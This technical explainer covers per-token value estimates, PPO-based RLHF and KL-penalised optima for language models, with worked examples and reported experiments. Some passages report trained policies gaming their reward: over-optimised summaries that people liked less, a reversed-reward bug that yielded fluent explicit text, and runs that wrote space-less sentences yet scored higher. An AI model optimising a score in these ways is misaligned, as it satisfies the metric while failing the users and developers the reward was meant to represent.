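# Training language models on per-token value estimates, compared with reinforcement learning from human feedback

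## What a per-token value is and how it can be used in training

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A per-token value is an estimate, made partway through a response, of how well the finished response will score if a particular token comes next. Developers have mostly used these estimates as a side calculation to make training less noisy. Some researchers have instead added them to a finished model's token probabilities, or trained a model to reflect them in its own probabilities. These methods and their vocabulary come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and reward.

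### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a task in terms of states, actions and rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, maps text generation onto these terms. The state is the prompt plus every token written so far. The action is the next token, which the model picks from a vocabulary of roughly 32,000 to 150,000 tokens. Adding that token to the end of the current state gives the next state. Generation continues until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. The reward usually arrives only then, as one number for the whole response. Many reinforcement learning problems give distant rewards less weight, but language model training usually counts a reward in full even when it is 500 tokens away.

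The *policy* is the language model being trained, viewed as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token. In a toy example, a model working on an algebra problem has written "The easiest way is to", and its policy gives "factor" a probability of 0.6, "expand" 0.3 and "guess" 0.1. The *base model* is a frozen copy from before this training began, so at the first step it gives the same probabilities. Later, the policy might give 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04, while the base model's probabilities remain unchanged.

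Rewards come from either a *reward model* or a program that checks the answer. A reward model is a separate network that reads a prompt and a complete response and returns a score. It is trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Under the standard formula, given in *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), the predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two scores. If one response scores 1.2 and another −0.4, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the first about 83% of the time. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, it can return 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

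Many implementations treat the entire response as a single action rather than treating each token as one, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Rafailov and colleagues see a contradiction in the usual practice of rewarding the response as a whole but optimising it token by token. This is mathematically sound, since a reward at the end is still a reward for the sequence. The practical difficulty is working out which tokens earned it.

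### V, Q, the advantage and KL divergence

The *state value*, V, is the average reward the policy would collect if it carried on from a given prefix many times over. When rewards are 1 for right and 0 for wrong, as Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, V is the probability of success. A V of 0.55 means that 55 continuations in 100 end in the right answer. The *action value*, Q, is the same average after fixing the next token, and the *advantage* is Q minus V. In the toy case the numbers might be these:

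| Next token | Policy's probability | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| factor | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| expand | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.25 |
| guess | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.45 |

V is the average of the Q column, weighted by the policy's probabilities, which comes to 0.55. The advantages always average to zero under the same weighting. A token's advantage measures how much better or worse it is than the policy's average, so "factor" has a negative advantage even though it leads to the right answer half the time.

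In most applications of reinforcement learning Q has to allow for luck. A robot that tells its hand to close may or may not end up holding the cup, and Q averages over both outcomes. Adding a token to a text involves no luck at all. Once the policy has chosen "expand", the next state is the old prefix plus "expand", with certainty, so Q of "expand" equals V of the prefix that now ends in "expand". Both are 0.8. Lambert writes the general rule as Q = r + V(next state), where r is any reward that arrives at that step, normally zero before the end. (In PPO-style training it is often not quite zero, because developers charge a penalty at each token for departing from the base model.)

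The advantage of a token is V after it minus V before it, so a network that predicts only V can score every token of a finished response by subtraction. These advantages sum to the final value minus the starting value. For example, if V starts at 0.55 and the answer turns out right, for a final value of 1, they sum to 0.45. Getting Q for all the tokens the policy did not choose takes more computation, because the network has to evaluate each one separately. A network with one Q output for every token in the vocabulary avoids these separate evaluations.

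The direct way to measure a value is to stop at a prefix, sample many continuations and count the successes. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with 64 continuations after each token of 1,610 responses to mathematics problems, stopping early only where a response had become hopeless. This took 4,047 GPU-hours. With 64 samples, the standard error is still about six percentage points when V is near 0.5, so small advantages can't be distinguished from noise. Training therefore usually relies on a *value network*, which estimates V or Q from the text alone. Manvi and colleagues describe the standard recipe, in which the network learns to predict the final reward from every position in a sampled response. They argue that this is hard because the network must infer both what earns a reward and how this particular policy tends to continue a response.

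*KL divergence* measures how far training has moved the policy. It takes the logarithm of the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, then averages the results, weighted by the new probabilities. *Definitions*, an appendix to Lambert's book, gives the formula. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. For the toy policy's move from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04, it is about 0.07 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence adds up over a response, so an average of 0.07 nats per token across 200 tokens gives a total of 14 nats.

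### Likely tokens and good tokens

Pretraining adjusts a model to give high probability to whichever token came next in a huge body of text, whether or not the text was good. A token's value depends on what happens after it, so a likely token can have a low value.

In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Aneja and colleagues (2024) examine one solution by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to a competition mathematics problem that it solved 31% of the time. They sampled 529 continuations after each token of the solution. At one point the model wrote "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, when the most likely token was "product", at 0.66. Writing "negative" raised the chance of success by at least 20 percentage points. Since advantages average to zero and "product" held nearly all the remaining probability, "product" must have been a worse-than-average choice.

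An unlikely token isn't necessarily a good one either. Later in the same solution, the model wrote "(a)", which had a probability of 0.12, instead of "(b)", which had 0.88, and the chance of success dropped by at least 20 percentage points.

Likely but bad tokens are common. Ko and colleagues looked for tokens after which the chance of success fell by more than sampling noise could explain, in practice at least 18 percentage points, and found 709 of them across seven models. Depending on the model, between 38% and 82% of these tokens were the model's top choice. Qwen3-8B had given nearly half of its bad tokens more than 99% probability, so always taking the most likely token would not have avoided them. All seven models had been trained further after pretraining, so their probabilities no longer reflected text frequencies alone, but a likely token could still have low value.

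A token with a negative advantage is not always a mistake, and the model can still reach the right answer after writing one. In one response by Qwen3-4B, the chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, though neither token was the miscalculated number. The chance rose to 0.80 once the model had written "But wait" and begun correcting itself, and the final answer was right. A training method that spread the final reward evenly over that response would have encouraged both of the damaging tokens. Abdin and colleagues describe an equation that can be solved either by cross-multiplying or by multiplying through by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but their model was more reliable with the first. A token's value depends on the policy generating the response, so value estimates go out of date as training changes that policy.

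### Three roles for a value

The first role of V is as a **baseline**. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, sample a response and then raise or lower the probability of each of its tokens according to a weight. Using the final reward as the weight makes training noisy, and subtracting V from it reduces the noise. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, a right answer from a prefix with a V of 0.9 was expected and gets a weight of only 0.1, while one from a prefix with a V of 0.1 gets 0.9. Lambert explains that subtracting any quantity that depends only on the prefix leaves the average update unchanged. A poor value network used this way therefore makes training less efficient but does not bias the policy's updates.

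That protection lasts only while the weight depends mostly on the observed reward. A setting called lambda controls how much it does. When lambda is 1, the weight is the observed reward minus V, and when it is 0, the weight is V after the token minus V before it, so the network's errors directly affect the update. Much current training uses no value network. Yang and colleagues describe methods such as GRPO as the default. GRPO compares each response's reward with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt.

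A value can also be **added to the base model's log probabilities**. The base model stays frozen while a separate network estimates Q, and at every step the system adds Q divided by the penalty strength, beta, to each token's log probability before sampling. With beta at 0.5, using the Q column from the toy case changes the token probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04, the same shift as before. If the base model writes everything after that token, the chance of success rises from 0.55 to 0.62, with 0.07 nats of divergence. A smaller beta would increase both. Yang and colleagues include ILQL and Q♯ in this group. The value network has to run alongside the base model whenever it writes. The method also lacks the safety margin that a baseline has, because if the network overrates a token, the system writes that token more often.

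The last possibility is to train the model so that **its own outputs encode the values**, so nothing extra has to run afterwards. Q-SFT, another method in the survey, does this with a modified form of supervised training. Rafailov and colleagues claim more broadly that the raw scores behind any language model's probabilities are already optimal Q-values for some reward, though perhaps a strange one. On that view, the purpose of training is to make that reward the one people want.

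Encoding Q-values as probabilities takes some care because probabilities must sum to one and Q-values need not. In the toy case, the Q-values sum to 1.4. One way to handle this is to read the values from the change in probabilities relative to the base model. The probability of "expand" rose from 0.30 to 0.46, and that of "factor" fell from 0.60 to 0.50. Taking the logarithm of each new-to-old ratio, subtracting the second from the first, and multiplying by beta gives 0.30, the gap between their Q-values of 0.8 and 0.5. This encoding preserves the differences between the tokens' Q-values but not their overall level.

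### The two standards of comparison

Two established methods serve as points of comparison, and one is PPO-based RLHF. Developers train a reward model on human preferences, let the policy write responses, and shift each token's probability according to its estimated advantage, which they calculate using a value network as a baseline. They also limit the size of each update and penalise KL divergence from the base model. Yang and colleagues date the method's first large-scale use on language models to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022.

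Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples many responses, keeps the best or the correct ones, and trains the model on them by ordinary next-token prediction. It uses no per-token values, so it trains the model to imitate every token in a kept response equally, including any that made a good response much less likely.

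## PPO with a learned value network, 2019 to 2022

PPO-based RLHF scores a response as a whole, then uses a value network to help divide the credit among its tokens, so the policy can learn to avoid some tokens even in a response that scored well. OpenAI researchers developed the procedure between 2019 and 2022, applying it first to short continuations of book passages and eventually to instructions that customers sent to GPT-3.

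### From human choices to a reward

Training starts from a model that can already do the task passably. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a pretrained model on Reddit posts paired with the posters' own summaries. They used a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the base model.

Labellers then read a post with two summaries and picked the better one. To learn from these choices, the researchers took another copy of the fine-tuned model, added an output layer that returns a single number, and trained this reward model on the loss

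loss = −log σ(score of the preferred summary − score of the rejected one)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between two scores into a predicted probability. For the earlier scores of 1.2 and −0.4, the loss is 0.18 if the labeller preferred the first summary and 1.78 if the labeller preferred the second, so the pairs the model gets badly wrong dominate its training. The loss depends only on the gap between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

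Other versions asked labellers to compare more than two responses at a time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers choose the best of four responses. They had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but labellers' standards drifted as the policy changed. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses, which yields up to 36 pairs per prompt. Shuffling those pairs as if they were independent made the reward model overfit within a single pass over the data, so the researchers kept all the pairs from each prompt in the same batch.

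### Rollouts and the charge for drifting

The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model and writes responses to a batch of prompts, 512 at a time for Stiennon and colleagues' smaller model. The reward model scores each finished response. Each token also receives a penalty for departing from the base model, equal to beta times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that token to the base model's.

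In the toy example, training raised the probability of "expand" from 0.30 to 0.46 and lowered that of "factor" from 0.60 to 0.50. With beta at 0.05, the KL term subtracts 0.021 from the reward when the policy writes "expand" and adds 0.009 when it writes "factor". Averaged over the tokens the policy samples, the net amount subtracted is beta times the KL divergence.

Every token in a response receives a KL penalty, which can slightly lower or raise its reward, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the 2020 summarisation system and published an example in which the final score is 4.50 and all the other rewards are KL penalties. The reward model's outputs at earlier tokens do not help, because it learned to score only complete responses. Huang and colleagues found that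 its outputs before the end token were almost always negative, whatever the quality of the text. A response that never reaches the end token has no valid score, so they assigned it −1.

### The value network and the advantage

The value network supplies the missing scores. In Stiennon and colleagues' system, it is a separate model the same size as the policy and starts as a copy of the reward model. It predicts the total remaining reward, including KL penalties, from the response so far. Lambert gives the value network's loss as half the squared difference between the prediction and a target, which in the simplest version is the total that actually followed. If that total is 1, the loss is 0.18 for a prediction of 0.4 and 0.02 for a prediction of 0.8. Over many rollouts, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average outcome, which is V.

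These predictions reach the policy through *generalised advantage estimation*. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, build it from the one-step error

δₜ = rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

where Vₜ is the network's prediction before token t, Vₜ₊₁ its prediction after that token, and rₜ the reward that arrives with it. After the end token nothing remains to earn, so V is zero there. The advantage estimate adds the later errors to the current one, shrinking each by a further factor of lambda (λ):

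Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

(The general formula can also discount later rewards.) A program starts at the last token and works backwards, using Aₜ = δₜ + λAₜ₊₁.

In the example below, a response has four tokens, the last of which is the end token, and earns a final reward of 1. The example omits KL penalties, and its predictions are made up.

| Token | V before | V after | Reward | δ | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0 |
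|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

With lambda at 1, the later predictions cancel, and token 2 gets an advantage of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. With lambda at 0, its advantage is its one-step error of −0.3, because the network's predicted reward fell after the token appeared. Training would therefore make token 2 more likely with lambda at 1 and less likely with lambda at 0.

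Suppose the response had instead received a reward of 0. With lambda at 1, the four advantages become −0.5, −0.7, −0.4 and −0.8. With lambda at 0, only the last one changes, to −0.8. The first three tokens get the same advantages whether the response succeeded or failed, because those advantages are computed entirely from the value network's predictions. The final reward can affect them only in later batches, after it has changed those predictions.

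The effect of an error in the value network depends on lambda. Suppose the network predicts 0.9 before token 3, when the true value is 0.4. With lambda at 1, token 3's advantage drops from 0.6 to 0.1 and no other token's advantage changes. A failed response from the same prefix would get −0.9 instead of −0.4. Every continuation loses the same 0.5, so the error only adds noise, as with any baseline. With lambda at 0, the error raises token 2's advantage from −0.3 to +0.2 and lowers token 3's from +0.4 to −0.1. The policy would then learn to write a harmful token more often and a helpful one less often, and extra rollouts would not average out the error.

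Stiennon and colleagues set lambda to 0.95. In the four-token example this gives 0.45, 0.26, 0.59 and 0.20, close to the results for lambda at 1. But the factor is applied again for each later token, so in a 48-token summary, the longest they allowed, the final reward has a direct weight of only about 0.09 (0.95 to the power of 47) in the first token's advantage. In a 500-token response the weight is practically zero. For early tokens, the value network therefore did much more than reduce noise, and its accuracy, which researchers came to doubt in 2024 and 2025, mattered a good deal.

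### The clipped update

PPO then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the rest. Writing rollouts is slow, so Stiennon and colleagues trained on each batch four times. After the first update, the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy wrote it, and maximises

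min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip holds the ratio within the given range. Huang and colleagues set ε to 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.30 and a positive advantage, the objective stops rewarding any increase beyond 0.36. If the advantage is negative, it stops rewarding any decrease below 0.24.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) calls the minimum a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective. Clipping stops a token's update only when its probability has already moved far enough in the right direction. If updates for other tokens have lowered a good token's probability from 0.30 to 0.20, the objective still pushes it back up.

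Only the KL penalty ties the policy to the base model. Clipping measures change from the policy that generated the current batch, so its reference point moves with every batch. A token whose probability rose by 20% per batch would go from 1% to more than 50% in 22 batches, and the smaller model's training run had nearly 2,000 batches.

### The experiments of 2019 to 2022

Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. 5,000 human choices were enough to teach it to continue book passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Labellers preferred its text to what the model wrote before this training 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

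The KL penalty was part of the task here, since labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, a policy trained on an automatic sentiment score wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!" The penalty does not ensure good content. A bug once reversed the reward but still kept the model close to natural language. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so while the researchers slept the model learned to produce it fluently from any starting point. Runs with the same beta and different random seeds could also end at quite different divergences, so for the style tasks the researchers adjusted beta during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats for cheerfulness and 6 for description.

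In summarisation, the policy learned mostly to copy. With 60,000 labels, its summaries beat human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles, but 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news were copied whole. It also lost to a simple rule that copies the first three sentences, winning only 45% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 40% on news. The researchers blamed the labels for these results. Copying is quick to check and rarely inaccurate, and labellers agreed with the researchers less than half the time on which of four summaries was best, whereas the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

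Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labellers closely, collected comparisons in large batches and used bigger models, of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the figure was about 65% after a correction for its longer summaries.

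They also tested how far they could optimise a policy against an earlier version of the reward model. Lowering beta from 0.10 to 0.05 let the divergence grow from 3.8 to 19 nats. Labellers liked the summaries more after light optimisation but less as it continued, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference. The final policies used a beta of 0.05, and the smaller model ended 18 nats from the base model and the larger one 14 nats.

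Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to general instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters with feedback from about 40 contractors. Labellers preferred the largest model's output to that of the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's output to that of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

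Despite the KL penalty, the trained models did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing pretraining updates into PPO. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model throughout, because training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, which made the larger model less suitable as a value network. The value network started from the reward model, so the largest policy learned from a value network about one-thirtieth of its size.

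These comparisons show that the whole procedure beat supervised training, but they give little evidence of how much the value network contributed. The most direct evidence comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who found that a policy earned more reward with a separate value network than when the two shared weights. This supports keeping the networks separate, since value updates can damage a shared policy early in training, but it does not show that the value predictions were accurate.

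### An objection to scoring only finished text

Giving a whole text one score at the end can seem an indirect way to teach a model which tokens to produce. A labeller who reads that the Nile is the longest river in Brazil knows which word is wrong, but RLHF records only that the text lost a comparison. The reward model then has to infer what the labeller disliked, and the value network and policy have to attribute the low score to particular tokens. Labellers could instead mark the wrong word, and training could lower its probability directly. GPT-3 had already learned to write long, coherent passages from next-token prediction, so good text does not obviously require reinforcement learning.

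One reply is that this changes less than it appears to. Training still needs a rule that turns marks into changes in probability, and an obvious choice is to treat each mark as a reward for that token and keep the KL penalty. That is still reinforcement learning, but with a horizon of one token, so no reward has to be divided among several tokens. The short horizon works only because every token gets a reward. If the only reward came at the end, training with this horizon would change the base model's probabilities only for the last token.

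The objection is persuasive for factual errors but weaker elsewhere. Stiennon and colleagues' policies improved most on coverage, meaning how much of a post's important content the summary includes, and a labeller can't mark a token that the summary left out. In mathematics, the tokens that most reduce the chance of success often don't look like errors, as in the Qwen3-4B example, so a labeller would struggle to find them.

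The 2019 and 2020 systems both used PPO with a KL penalty, so the improvement between them more likely came from better labels and larger models than from PPO. It is also unclear how far the gains extend to other people, since a model trained on particular people's choices should be expected to please them. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this by recruiting labellers who had supplied no training data. These labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group.

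### Four models at once

PPO-based RLHF uses four language models during training: the policy, the frozen base model, the reward model and the value network. If each has 6.9 billion parameters stored at two bytes per parameter, the weights take about 55 gigabytes in total. The policy and value network also need memory for gradients and the optimiser's running averages. Huang and colleagues trained models of that size on machines with eight H100 GPUs, and still had to move the base and reward models from GPU memory to main memory. Stiennon and colleagues report using about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning.

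PPO was also hard to implement correctly. In 2024, Huang and colleagues published what they describe as the first open reproduction of the 2020 scaling results, and listed more than 20 details that mattered. For example, dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, has to be off, because otherwise PPO's probability ratios differ from 1 before the policy has changed. Their best 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat the human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time, with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

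In two of their runs with 1-billion-parameter models, the policies drifted about 50 and 85 nats from the base model and began writing sentences with no spaces between the words. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. Yet both runs earned a higher total reward than the others, even after the KL penalty. PPO had successfully optimized the objective, but the objective allowed the policy to get a high score by drifting far from the base model.

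Alternatives to PPO remove different parts of it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs, without rollouts, a separate reward model or a value network. GRPO keeps the rollouts but drops the value network. Lambert attributes this choice to the memory saved by not having an extra model and to the lack of an established method for training a good value function from a language model. GRPO usually uses one score per response and gives every token in that response the same advantage.

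## Which distribution each training signal aims at

PPO aims at the one distribution that maximises expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the base model. Its clipping and value network affect how training proceeds but don't change this target. When rewards are pass or fail, filtering aims at almost the same distribution, but picking tokens by value alone aims at a very different one.

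### The penalised optimum

It is easiest to begin with a single token. Suppose each candidate token a has a known value Q(a) and a base probability b(a). The task is to find the new probabilities p(a) that maximise

Σ p(a) Q(a) − β Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / b(a))

where Σ is a sum over all tokens. The first sum is the expected value and the second is the KL divergence. A reasonable guess is to multiply each base probability by exp(Q/β), so that better tokens gain, and then divide by the total, Z, so that the results sum to one:

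p*(a) = b(a) exp(Q(a)/β) / Z

Rearranging gives Q(a) = β ln(p*(a)/b(a)) + β ln Z. After substituting this into the objective, the base probabilities cancel, leaving

β ln Z − β KL(p, p*)

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the same identity for whole responses. The first term doesn't depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. So the guess was right, and p* is the only maximum. The objective's value at that point, β ln Z, is the *penalised value* V of the prefix. Writing Z as exp(V/β) gives the usual form:

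p*(a) = b(a) × exp((Q(a) − V)/β)

Adding 10 to every reward raises Q and V equally, so a reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't matter. The scale does, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta.

A full response needs the same calculation at every token, starting from the last. At the last token, Q is the reward, and the formula gives V for the prefix before it. Because adding a token is deterministic, that V is also the Q of the token that completed the prefix, and the calculation repeats back to the prompt. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the KL divergence over a whole response equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so solving one token at a time also solves the problem for the whole response.

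Each of these penalised values is the expected reward when the optimal policy writes the rest of the response, minus the KL penalty it incurs in doing so. The ordinary Q of a token under the base model is the expected reward when the base model writes the rest.

### A shortcut for text

Nobody can work backwards through every possible response, but text allows a shortcut, which Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, use as the basis of their method. Because V = β ln Z, exp(V/β) is the base model's average of exp(Q/β) over the next token. Each token's Q is the V of the prefix it creates, so exp(Q/β) at one token is an average of exp(Q/β) at the next. Following these averages to the end of the response gives

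Q = β ln E[exp(reward/β)]

where E is an average over complete continuations written by the base model. The optimal policy has dropped out of the right-hand side. Researchers can therefore estimate the optimal policy's values by sampling from the frozen base model and scoring the results, without having found that policy. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with PPO, whose value network has to track a policy that keeps changing. The base model's distribution of rewards doesn't depend on beta either, so a network that has learned it can serve any beta.

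The shortcut fails when chance, rather than the model, determines what comes next. For example, if a model sends a query to a search engine, the query's value is a plain average of V over the results that might come back. The shortcut would overrate risky queries because it treats the search results as if the model could choose them.

With pass/fail rewards of 1 and 0, the formula needs only s, the base model's chance of success after the token:

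Q = β ln(1 − s + s × exp(1/β))

If s is 0.2, Q is 0.30 with beta at 1, 0.68 with beta at 0.2 and 0.92 with beta at 0.05. A small beta reduces the penalty for steering the rest of the response towards one of the successes, so a token with poor odds can still have a high penalised value. When beta is small, Q is close to 1 − β ln(1/s), the reward for succeeding minus the penalty for that steering. As Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Soft Policy Optimization*, the penalised value approaches the average reward as beta grows and the best available reward as beta shrinks to zero.

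Suppose a model has three possible next tokens, A, B and C, with base probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. If the base model writes the rest, the response succeeds 20% of the time after A, 60% after B and 90% after C, which averages to 33.5% overall. With beta at 0.2, the penalised Q-values are 0.68, 0.90 and 0.98, and V is 0.78. At the optimum, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.42, 0.44 and 0.13.

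### The optimum as Bayesian updating

Cohen and colleagues also interpret the optimum through Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior over responses, exp(reward/β) is the likelihood, and the penalised optimum is the posterior. To make the likelihood a probability, they score a success as 0 and a failure as −1, a shift that leaves the optimum unchanged. With β = 0.2, the likelihood is 1 for a success and about 0.0067 for a failure.

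*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Ul Haque and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about image generators, but it restates the general result that accepting each base-model sample with a probability equal to this likelihood produces exact draws from the penalised optimum. Out of 1,000 responses in the example, this procedure accepts all 335 successes and, on average, 4 or 5 of the 665 failures. About 42% of the accepted responses begin with A, as the formula predicts, and 1.3% are failures.

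A token's penalised advantage, Q minus V, is then beta times the change in the log probability of acceptance. Before the choice, a response has a 0.339 chance of acceptance. Choosing A multiplies that chance by 0.605, to 0.205, and A's probability falls by the same factor, from 0.70 to 0.42.

In the Bayesian reading, the KL penalty preserves variety by keeping some probability on every response the base model could write. Without the penalty, if one response scores highest, the best policy writes that response every time. This loss of variety would be a correct solution to the objective even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration. The Bayesian reading also separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it, since developers can approximate the same posterior by training, by filtering samples or by adjusting probabilities during generation.

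One can accept the algebra and still doubt that this distribution is a good target. If one answer is the best, a user may have no reason to want any other. A developer who wants ten varied answers could reward variety across the ten directly, instead of relying on closeness to web text to produce it. On this view, the KL penalty is just a practical way to keep the policy exploring and to stop it from changing too fast for the reward model to stay accurate. A carefully tuned PPO run might not need the penalty, because small updates and early stopping also limit drift.

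The main argument for keeping the base model as a prior is that the reward is rarely perfect. A reward model is most reliable on text similar to its training data, so the base model's probabilities contain information that the reward lacks. Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimised summaries support this. The argument is weaker when a program can check answers without error and the user needs only one correct answer. Even then, the Bayesian reading doesn't determine beta, because developers choose how strongly a failure should count as evidence against a response.

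### Filtering as the limiting case

Filtering goes one step further than the acceptance procedure and throws out the last 4 or 5 failures. Among the responses that remain, the share beginning with a given token is

base probability × chance of success / overall success rate

A gets 0.70 × 0.2 / 0.335, or 0.42, B gets 0.45, and C gets 0.13. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, note that this filtered distribution keeps the relative probabilities of correct responses. If the base model was twice as likely to write one correct proof as another, that proof is still twice as likely under the filtered distribution.

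As beta approaches zero, the likelihood of a failure, exp(−1/β), vanishes and the penalised optimum becomes the filtered distribution. At any larger beta some failures remain. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) gives their share, for a base success rate S, as

(1 − S) / (S × exp(1/β) + 1 − S)

In the example, this is 42% with beta at 1, 21% with beta at 0.5 and 1.3% with beta at 0.2. The same beta can have very different effects on different base models. Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% success requires a beta of about 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate and calculating beta from it.

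Filtering multiplies the probability of every successful response by 1/0.335, where 0.335 is the base model's success rate. Its KL divergence from the base model over the whole response is therefore ln(1/0.335), or 1.09 nats, however long the responses are. A base success rate of 1% would give 4.6 nats. Dymetman shows that no distribution that always succeeds can be closer to the base model, because any other has the same 1.09 nats of divergence plus its own divergence from the filtered distribution. Stiennon and colleagues' larger summarisation policy has a divergence of 14 nats, the same as filtering that keeps one response in 1.2 million.

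The match between filtering and the penalised optimum depends on the reward being pass or fail. With graded rewards, shrinking beta to zero leaves only the highest-scoring responses, while a filter may keep everything above a threshold. Anil and colleagues prove that any filter that favours higher rewards produces a penalised optimum, but for a reshaped reward. For instance, keeping the better of two samples replaces the reward with the logarithm of the fraction of base-model responses that a response beats. The factor multiplying a response's probability is then twice as large for one that beats 90% of them as for one that beats 45%, regardless of the gap between their scores.

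Filtering gives no more protection against a bad reward than the penalised optimum does. If the checker accepts some wrong answers, each method raises the probabilities of those answers by the same factor as those of the right answers.

### Four rules for the same choice

The table applies four rules to the example, with beta set to 0.2. The last column assumes the base model writes everything after this token.

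| Rule | A | B | C | KL at this token (nats) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, for comparison | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Highest value only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| Base × exp(ordinary Q/β) | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Penalised optimum | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Filtering | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

The penalised optimum and filtering also change later tokens, so the last column understates how well they do. After A, for example, filtering keeps only the one continuation in five that succeeds. Over the whole response, the penalised optimum succeeds 98.7% of the time with 1.01 nats of divergence, and filtering succeeds every time with 1.09 nats. Always picking C and leaving the rest to the base model gives 90% success with 3.00 nats. Most of the useful change comes after this token, so shifting a lot of probability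 here adds unnecessary divergence.

Using ordinary Q-values gives the exact optimum for a narrower problem, in which training can change only this token, as in the "factor" and "expand" example. On that assumption, choosing A means accepting an 80% chance of failure, so the rule multiplies the probability of C relative to A by about 33. The penalised optimum multiplies it by only 4.4, because it accounts for training also changing later tokens to make success after A more likely. Applying the ordinary-Q rule at every token makes a full correction each time, as though training would not also correct later tokens.

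Ordinary and penalised Q-values rank tokens in the same order when rewards are pass/fail, but may rank them differently when rewards are graded. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, going left always earns 0.1, while going right earns 1 with a probability of 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The ordinary Q-values are 0.1 for left and 0.05 for right, so a policy based on them goes left more and more often as beta shrinks. With beta at 0.1, the penalised Q-values are 0.10 for left and 0.70 for right, because a policy that goes right can then learn to take the path that earns 1.

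They also argue that the ordinary-Q policy can end up further from the base model. Their calculation counts only the first choice, but finding the successful path on the right adds another 3.00 nats. Including that, the ordinary-Q policy ends up further away only if the base model was more than 20 times as likely to go right as left. Several systems that steer a frozen model use ordinary Q-values anyway.

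### Reaching the target

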